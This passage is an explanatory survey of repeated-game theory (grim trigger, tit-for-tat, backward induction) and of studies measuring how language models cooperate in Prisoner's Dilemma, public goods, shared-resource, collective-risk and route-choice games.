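When two players meet again, each can base their next choice on what the other has just done. Defecting still earns more in any single round, but the other player may respond by not cooperating in later rounds.

### Grim trigger and the value of later rounds

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and after each round there is a probability δ (delta) of another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is five when δ = 0.8. The simplest strategy that can sustain cooperation is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

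To see when it works, compare what a player expects from cooperating and from defecting against a partner who plays grim trigger:

1. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round. The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is R(1 + δ + δ² + …) = R/(1 − δ).
2. A player who defects now earns T once. The partner then defects for good, and the best response to that is to defect too, which earns P in each later round. The expected total is T + δP/(1 − δ).
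3. Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting 7. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.3 and defecting about 3.7, so the threat no longer deters defection. The calculation is the same in every round because the expected number of remaining rounds never changes.

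Unlike the threats Schelling described, grim trigger needs nothing to bind the player who uses it. Once both players expect permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so each has a reason to carry out the punishment. For the same reason, two players who defect from the start are also in equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but doesn't guarantee it.

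The argument extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the base game, provided δ is high enough. In their four dilemmas, the same formula gives thresholds of 1/4 for the Traveler's Dilemma, 1/2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 for the partner in the Trust Game. They set δ at 0.8, above all of these thresholds.

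### A known last round

The argument fails if the players know which round is the last. Suppose they know there will be ten. The tenth round cannot affect any later round, so both defect in it, as they would in a one-time game. Since they will do so whatever happens in the ninth round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the players defect throughout. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

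The conclusion requires each player to be sure that the other reasons in the same way, to be sure that the other is sure of this too, and so on through all ten steps. Without that certainty, a player can score higher by cooperating. For example, against a scripted partner that cooperates until someone defects, a player who always defects earns 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 points over ten rounds, while a player who always cooperates earns 20. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 21.

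Experimenters therefore have to decide what to tell the players about when the game will end. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports one tournament with a fixed 50 rounds and another with a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments with stopping chances of 10, 25 and 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, δ is 0.25, which is too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in the game above.

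### Tit-for-tat and its limits

Tit-for-tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments, punishes a defection with a single defection and then cooperates again if its partner does. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gains T − R in the first round and loses R − S in the next. To deter this, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is again 1/2 with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. With Axelrod's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, however, this milder punishment requires a δ of at least 2/3, while grim trigger still requires only 1/2.

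Tit-for-tat can never score more than its partner within a match, because it defects only after the partner has defected and so can't exploit the partner more often than the partner has exploited it. It won the tournaments on its average score across matches, by cooperating with many different programs while losing little to those that defected. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) lists three traits that Axelrod's work associated with success: a "nice" player is not the first to defect, a "retaliatory" one answers an unprovoked defection, and a "forgiving" one returns to cooperation when the partner does.

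Tit-for-tat has two weaknesses besides the dependence on luck and on the other entrants that Knight and colleagues found. It never exploits a partner who would cooperate regardless, and it copes badly with mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and their average falls from 2 points a round to 1.5. Two grim trigger players would do worse, getting 1 point each per round for the rest of the game.

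A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift recovers from such accidents. It repeats its last action after earning R or T and changes it after earning S or P. After one accidental defection, both players defect in the next round, earn P, and switch back to cooperating. Its drawback is that it cooperates every second round against a partner who always defects. Errors matter for language models because their choices are partly random, so even a model following a reciprocal strategy may defect occasionally.

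### Early language models

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (preprint 2023; *Nature Human Behaviour* 2025), reports one of the first large tests of language models in repeated games. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models. Their prompt said that the game would last ten rounds and listed the points for each outcome, but it didn't give the models a goal.

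The researchers used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player received 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 10 and the other player 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result held when the researchers changed the labels, the cover story and the length of the game, or gave the model an explicit goal.

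Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, but its scripted partner never retaliated, so defecting earned 10 points a round, compared with 8 for cooperating. When they told GPT-4 in advance how the partner would behave, it defected in all ten rounds, which was the best response. When they told it instead that the partner sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again, as people do in similar experiments.

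GPT-4 made a clearer error in Battle of the Sexes. Each player earned 10 points when both chose that player's favourite event, 7 when both chose the other's, and nothing when they chose differently. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers wrote a script that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched the script only half the time and earned 50 points over ten rounds. It would have earned 85 by following the script's pattern.

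The researchers found that GPT-4 could predict the alternation but didn't act on it. They then asked it to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. In the 2023 preprint, GPT-4 began alternating in the sixth round with this method. The method also improved coordination with human players, who more often believed they were playing another person.

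Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round games against a partner that cooperated with a fixed probability. They told each model to get as many points as possible in the long run. Llama 3 cooperated almost always when the partner always cooperated, and less than 30 per cent of the time otherwise. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became much more generous as the partner cooperated more, and the researchers judged these two models more cooperative than people. No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once.

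But these random partners did not react to the model's moves, so defecting in every round would have earned the most. Llama 3 came closest to doing this. It couldn't know that a partner who always cooperated would never retaliate, and a player can't find this out without defecting.

The experiment also showed how much the history in the prompt can affect play. When Llama 2 faced a partner that always defected and the prompt included every past round, it soon switched to defecting. It then gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50, a change that a shorter test would have missed. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it continued to defect.

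### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

The largest study of this kind is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which Felipe Affonso published in April 2026. It covers 25 models from seven developers, 38 games, 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt included the number of rounds and the full history, and it labelled the actions with neutral letters, in random order. The sample prompt doesn't give the model a goal.

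Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten cooperation games, according to the supplementary table, although some of the paper's figures label them as Prisoner's Dilemma rates. Four of the games are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three are public goods games, and the others involve a shared resource, a split restaurant bill and a crowded bar.

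The models differed much less in coordination and strategic depth than in cooperation. Affonso measures the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games that reward thinking several steps ahead. The same calculation on the cooperation rates gives about 0.5. The similarity in coordination may come partly from the choice of games, because that category includes matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which good players match only half the time.

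Cooperation also changed between model generations. At OpenAI, it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. At Google, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's headline figure of a 33-fold fall at OpenAI compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a line of smaller models. The fall from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini is eightfold.

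Neither trend holds for all of a company's models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent for GPT-5.3 and 48.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.2 per cent and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 35.7 per cent. Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation, but this mostly reflects the results for Anthropic, whose four larger models all scored between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. The scores for OpenAI's and Google's models each span about 50 percentage points.

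The models also faced different partners. Sixteen cheaper models played each other, themselves and scripts, with five trials for each combination. The nine larger models played only scripts, with one trial each. This affects comparisons such as the 32-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku's. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did and responded at its usual rates, the gap would shrink to about 17 points. This adjustment is rough because partners also cooperate more with a model that cooperates.

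### Reciprocity and the last round

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round. This table gives those figures, in per cent, together with cooperation in particular rounds for eight of the models:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
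| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Most of the cooperative models reciprocate. The Claude models cooperated in every first round. They cooperated less in later rounds, probably because some scripted opponents defected, since the models seldom cooperated just after a defection. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated with anyone. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after an opponent's defection (22.2 per cent of the time) than after its cooperation (14.3 per cent). The same model had contributed the most in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game.

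Affonso describes the larger Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders close to grim trigger, because the Gemini models almost never cooperated right after a defection. The figures in the last column can't distinguish the two strategies, since neither cooperates right after a defection. The strategies differ later, when a partner who has defected starts to cooperate again and only tit-for-tat resumes cooperation. The paper also applies its cut-offs unevenly, labelling GPT-4.1 a strict reciprocator although it meets the condition for a grudge-holder.

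Affonso finds three patterns in the tenth and last round, when no partner can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about half of the ninth rounds and none of the tenth. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected in nearly every round of the game. Models from the same company didn't always behave alike. GPT-4.1 behaved much like Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half.

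Affonso links Gemini's pattern to a 1982 economic model in which players build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it at the end. The pattern is also the best response to a scripted partner that plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger, as the 21-point calculation above showed. For the Claude models, Affonso suggests that training has made cooperation a goal in itself, and notes that they mention fairness in their written reasoning even in the last round. He acknowledges that they may instead not be applying backward induction to these choices. Telling them to maximise their own points would help to separate the two explanations. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but didn't do so at scale.

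Human players cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end, according to research Affonso cites. That is more than Gemini 3 Pro and much less than the Claude models. He also compares the models' overall rates with human averages: people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas and contribute 37.7 per cent of the available money in public goods games. The comparison with one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas is less informative because the models played ten rounds.

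### Why the same models defect in one-time games

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, but cooperated 69.0 and 56.8 per cent of the time, respectively, in Affonso's repeated games. The two results are compatible, because a player who cares only about points has no reason to cooperate in a game played once but may have good reason to cooperate repeatedly with a partner who reciprocates.

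Tewolde and colleagues' experiments show the effect of repetition most directly, because the instruction to maximise points stayed the same. On their scale, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average payoff across the four dilemmas rose from 0.07 in one-time games to 0.59 in repeated games with an unknown end. The models' explanations often mentioned influencing the partner. Changing δ to 0.7 or 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma made little difference, which fits the theory, since both values are above the threshold of 1/2.

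The models still fell well short of full cooperation. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before any partner had defected.

The length of the game can't explain everything, however. No round follows the tenth in Affonso's games either, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in that round 32 per cent of the time. One possible reason is the lack of a stated goal. Another is that nine rounds of history, which a one-time prompt lacks, make continued cooperation seem natural.

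### The same game for larger and smaller stakes

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should not change the choices of a player who cares only about payoffs. The dominant action and the equilibria stay the same, and the multiplier cancels out of the grim trigger threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* to test whether a model's cooperation rate depends on the size of the numbers in the prompt.

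Their Prisoner's Dilemma was framed as a criminal interrogation. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. Copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds and were told the number of rounds. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic and instructed the agents to minimise their total penalty. Each agent's prompt also contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". In total, the models played 10,000 games.

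Every model's cooperation rate changed with the multiplier:

| Model | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | 63.6 |

Each of these ranges is a maximum minus a minimum, so it would be positive by chance alone. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the multipliers among the games 2,000 times, and rarely got ranges as large as the real ones. Most of the biggest changes were at the low end, where the penalties are fractions. The models often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points and did not resemble any individual model's results.

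The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. Each model's range was about twice as large in its most sensitive language as in its least sensitive one, and English was the most sensitive for four of the five models. The study doesn't show that language itself caused this, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. A model that followed this instruction literally would have had a different goal.

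At the two smallest multipliers, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish than when told that they were cooperative. For Claude and Gemini the difference reversed at larger multipliers, while Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona overall at both small and large multipliers. The researchers don't know why. The interrogation story may partly explain the effect, since a "cooperative" suspect is normally one who talks to the police, but it wouldn't explain why the size of the penalties matters. Every agent had one of the two personas, so the table doesn't show how the models play without one.

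Han and colleagues also compared each agent's ten moves with four standard strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Most sequences matched none of them exactly. A classifier then chose the closest strategy. About 95 per cent of the sequences it labelled tit-for-tat broke that rule at least once, so the label means only that a model's play resembles tit-for-tat.

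A report of a single cooperation rate, or of a ranking based on one, should therefore state the payoffs, language, goal, number of rounds and partners used. Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one multiplier and the most cooperative at another. Changing only the units shifted its cooperation rate across a range of 64 points, almost as wide as the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models.

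## Groups, shared resources and collective risk

When one of two players defects, the other knows who did it and can stop cooperating without hurting anyone else. In a larger group, a player who stops cooperating to punish one defector also hurts everyone who cooperated. Each player also has less influence on the result, and there may be many ways to share the work.

### One player among many

The standard model of a group dilemma is the public goods game, which appeared earlier with three and four players. In general, if each of n players starts with E units, player i pays x<sub>i</sub> into the pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool by m before sharing it equally, then

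payoff of player i = E − x<sub>i</sub> + (m/n) × (sum of all payments)

Each unit contributed to the pool returns m/n units to the contributor and m units to the group. The game is therefore a dilemma when m is more than 1 but less than n. Suppose four players have 10 units each and m is 2. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 20, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. If only one player keeps their 10 units, that player ends up with 10 + (2/4) × 30 = 25 and the others with 15 each.

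A contributor's own return shrinks as the group grows. If the pool is doubled and split equally, each contributor gets back 67 per cent of their contribution in a group of three, 20 per cent in a group of ten and 2 per cent in a group of a hundred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan and Brooks object to generalising from this. They argue that in realistic cases each further contribution is worth less than the one before, so the incentive to defect depends on how many others cooperate, not on group size.

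Retaliation is also harder to direct at a particular player, and *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) gives this as the reason that reciprocity breaks down in larger groups. This happens, for example, with the group version of tit-for-tat that *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) calls proportional tit-for-tat. A player using it cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round. Suppose five such players start by cooperating and a sixth always defects. In the second round, each of the five has seen four of the five others cooperate, so they cooperate with probability 0.8. Their expected cooperation rate then falls by a fifth every round, to 64 per cent in the third and 13 per cent in the tenth, although they defect only in response to defection.

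Grim trigger can still sustain cooperation in theory. If contributions to the pool are doubled and players choose between paying everything and paying nothing, the required probability of another round rises from 1/4 in a group of three to 4/9 in a group of ten, and it never exceeds 1/2. But a single accidental defection ends cooperation for the whole group. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer than six, and selfish ones did better in larger groups. Fining only the defector would avoid punishing the other players, but each player would rather someone else paid to impose the fine.

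Contributions to some public goods achieve nothing unless they reach a threshold. The encyclopedia's example is a vote that one side wins only if at least 13 of its 25 supporters turn out. A single vote is useless if nobody else votes, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to abstain. It is also an equilibrium for exactly 13 to vote, because the side would lose if any of them stayed home and the other 12 have no reason to turn out. There are 5,200,300 ways to choose the 13. All of them produce the same total payoff, but each supporter prefers those in which they don't have to vote.

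### A shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of how language models manage a shared resource. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, then sees the others' catches and can discuss them. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The game lasts twelve months. In two other versions with the same mathematics, the agents share a pasture or pollute a river.

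A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 for each of the five agents. If one agent takes an eleventh ton, the group must catch two tons less the next month to refill the lake, but that agent's share of the loss is only 0.4 tons. If everyone reasons this way, the lake empties quickly. For example, if each agent catches 15 tons, the remaining 25 tons grow back to only 50, and the normal catch of 10 each would then empty the lake.

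Eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison never sustained the shared resource for all twelve months, and several exhausted every resource in the first month. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, sustaining the resource for the full twelve months in 53 per cent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo with 40 per cent. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit to a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

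The agents lasted longer when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, an idea from moral philosophy called universalisation. But the prompt also told them the largest catch the lake could sustain, so the improvement may come from better arithmetic as much as from moral reasoning.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the work and confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery with or without this prompt, while smaller ones needed it. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o Mini and found, in only five runs per mixture, that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave similarly. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents first reason about whether they have the same role and are competing for the same thing. Each then takes exactly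 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it. The lake is a favourable case for similar agents because the best plan is for all of them to do the same thing.

### A target and a risk of losing everything

In GovSim, a model that takes a modest share does well whether or not it understands how the lake works. Huynh and colleagues' October 2026 study used a game in which the best payment depends on a probability, p, that the experimenter can change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and everyone then sees the payments. If the pool contains at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it contains less, they lose all of it with probability p.

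Paying 2 units in every round is the fair share, which comes to 20 units per player and reaches the target exactly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on p:

1. If all six players pay the fair share, each keeps 20 units for certain.
2. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, which is 40(1 − p) on average.
3. The two plans are equally good when 40(1 − p) = 20, so p = 1/2.

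The group does best on average by paying nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly 120 when p is above 1/2. Any money paid beyond the target of 120, or into a pool that falls short of it, is wasted.

The same comparison determines what one player should do. If the other five have paid 100 units between them, the sixth can pay 20 and keep 20, or pay nothing and keep 40(1 − p) on average. Paying is at least as good only if p is 1/2 or more. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium at any risk below 1, since no player can supply 120 units alone. At high risk there are also many unequal equilibria, as *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* notes for games of this kind. Any set of payments that adds up to 120 is an equilibrium if nobody pays more than 40p. At p = 0.9, for example, three players could pay 36 units each, one could pay 12 and two could pay nothing.

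The game comes from a climate change experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which people played for real money. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups narrowly missed the target, which was the worst possible result because they paid nearly the full amount and still faced the risk.

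### Paying whatever the risk

Huynh and colleagues tested five models. In the first experiment, six copies of one model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0 to 1. These are the results over all the risk levels:

| Model | Players who paid exactly 2 in every round (%) | Games that reached the target (%) | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99.7 | 100 | 20.0 |
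| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 70 | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 98 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 2 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2 | 100 | 5.0 |

Players who always followed the better plan would average 25.5 units. Players who never paid anything would average 20, because the average risk in the experiment was one-half. Gemini only matched the 20-unit average, and the other four models did worse.

All the models except Grok paid close to the fair share at every positive risk level. For Gemini, this was the best plan at high risk but a poor one at low risk. At p = 0.1, each player kept 20 units but could have expected 36 if nobody had paid. Grok's groups always reached the target and then kept paying when they no longer needed to. Qwen's groups nearly always failed, because almost every copy paid 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Each group would have succeeded if its members had repeated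 their ninth-round payment.

At zero risk, when every payment is wasted, four of the five models still paid about as much as usual. This table gives the average payment per player, out of 40 units, under the basic prompt and the two variants described earlier:

| Model | Zero risk, basic prompt | Zero risk, plain wording | Zero risk, stated goal | 10% risk, stated goal | 90% risk, stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
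| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When given the goal of caring only about their own cash, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units when the risk was 10 per cent. A player very afraid of ending up with nothing might do the same. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low payment at low risk to the fair share at high risk. The researchers tested only one wording of this goal, so another wording might have had a different effect.

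The models' payments did not always match their answers to direct questions. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying the fair share or paying nothing earned more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their payments in the game stayed almost the same.

A steady payment is weak evidence of strategic skill. If the researchers had tested Gemini only at 90 per cent risk, it would have looked like an ideal player, since every group reached the target without wasting a unit. But it made the same payments in the tests at lower risk, when they were a mistake. One possible explanation is that an even split is a focal point. With a target of 120 units, six players and ten rounds, the obvious payment is 2 units per player per round, and deleting the prompt's two hints about an equal split did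 not lower any model's average payment.

### Scripted partners and mixed tables

The models did react to the other players. When Huynh and colleagues grouped one model with five scripted partners who each paid a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in payments for every model but Grok. The risk explained at most 5 per cent, including its interaction with partner type. It would have explained half of the variation for a player that always chose the best response.

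A player whose partners always pay nothing cannot reach the target, and partners who always pay 4 reach it by themselves in six rounds. A player who knew this would pay nothing in either case, but no model did so consistently. The models played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the fair share happened to be the best response.

The clearest errors are payments made after the outcome was certain. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid at most about 1 unit per game at that stage. Qwen paid about 12 units after stingy partners had made the target unreachable, and Grok paid about 16 after generous partners had reached it. Some of these payments may come from miscounting the pool.

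A strategy that works well among copies of the same model can fail in a mixed group. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini players paid exactly their fair share, which left no margin, so one missing payment of 2 units in the last round was enough to put everyone's savings at risk. Groups of Claude or Grok players usually reached the target even with a Qwen player because they paid more than necessary. With five Qwen players, adding one Grok player was enough to reach the target in most games.

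Within any one group, whoever pays less ends up with more, because all six players face the same risk. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy others who earn more, so which behaviour spreads depends on the size of the population. Suppose that, at 90 per cent risk, five players pay 20 units each and the sixth pays 18, which makes the group miss the target. The five expect to earn 2 units each and the sixth expects 2.2. If these six are the whole population, imitation favours the player who paid too little. In a larger population, some players who pay 20 are in groups that succeed. They earn 20 units, so agents can copy them instead.

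In the simulations with six agents, selection favoured Qwen. At 90 per cent risk, the selected groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. It still favoured Qwen at low risk, where contributing less is better for the group as well as the individual. The favoured model also changed when the researchers weakened selection or removed a candidate, so these results don't establish which model would spread in a real market.

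### Cleaning rivers and stripping orchards

In the collective-risk game, players get all the rules in the prompt. Guo and colleagues released OpenSocialJax in October 2026 to test models that have to learn the rules while dealing with one another. It has two worlds, each with five agents that move around a map and earn points only from the apples they eat themselves. The agents can't talk and can see only part of the map.

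The cleaning world, OpenCleanup, extends the Cleanup game described earlier. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough, and waste comes in five colours and three shades. An agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two parts in order. Seven of the 16 possible combinations do something useful, and the agents have to discover which. In the harvesting world, OpenHarvest, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. An apple's value and regrowth speed depend on its colour and ripeness in ways the agents must also work out. Each world has more than 57 million possible sets of hidden rules.

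The agents play five trials of up to 400 steps, all with the same map and rules. Before each new trial, every agent rewrites its notes as a short list of lessons that it can consult later. Guo and colleagues tested eight models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Teams of five copies of the same model played each world with three sets of hidden rules, which is a small sample for comparing models.

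Almost every model improved between the first and second trials of the cleaning world, but for several the gain then faded as fewer agents did the cleaning. Guo and colleagues measure how evenly the agents share the work with the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the work. This number is 5 if all five agents clean equally, and 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 2.5 if one does 60 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. It fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which seems to have been slow to learn the tools.

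A team can do well with a few specialised cleaners, so a fall in the number of agents who clean isn't always a sign of selfishness. The total amount of cleaning distinguishes specialisation from free-riding. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both cleaning and earnings high. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The agents saw their own apples but not how much the team's cleaning had contributed to them, so their experience could mislead them about the value of cleaning.

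Every team exhausted the orchard before the end of every trial. This would have done no harm in the final step, because the orchard resets between trials, but most teams stripped the trees early and earned little more than a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. Claude Opus 5.5 teams made their apples last much longer by waiting for more to grow back. They did this best in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all of their agents concluded that saving apples wasn't worthwhile because the others ate them, even though the others were copies of the same model.

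Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In the cleaning world, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the work while DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent noticed this and kept cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. However, Claude earned far less than it had in its single-model team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

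In the orchard, Claude gave up on conserving apples, writing that "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile", and the team emptied the orchard as fast as the weaker models had on their own. In the river world, a lone cleaner can make the water clean enough for apples to grow, whatever the others do, but an agent that leaves an apple on a tree in the orchard can't stop another agent from eating it. Cooperating in the orchard therefore achieves little unless most of the team does it, so Claude's change of mind was a sensible response to its partners.

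### Fifty drivers and two roads

Taking 10 tons of fish or paying 2 units works if everyone does it. Other shared resources require group members to act differently from one another. Two identical roads carry traffic best when half the drivers take each, but no driver has a reason to be in one half rather than the other. All the drivers benefit from an even split, though each would prefer an emptier road.

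Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave this problem to groups of 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini. If n of N drivers take a road, the journey takes

20 + 80 × n/N minutes

An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and a road that everyone takes needs 100. Each agent chose a road every day for 60 days, knowing its own last five journeys. The researchers compared four kinds of daily announcement, with ten groups for each:

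| Announcement | Typical average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 |

With no announcement, almost all the agents switched roads together every morning. The tip alone produced a nearly even split. When the researchers added the warning of a rush, about 96 per cent of the agents used the same road and stayed there. Each agent apparently avoided the empty road because it expected the others to move there.

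The crowding was not an equilibrium, because an agent could have saved time by switching roads alone. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the busy road took 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched would have needed only 26.4. The agents experienced these delays every day, yet none of the ten groups escaped this crowding when the researchers extended the game to 100 days.

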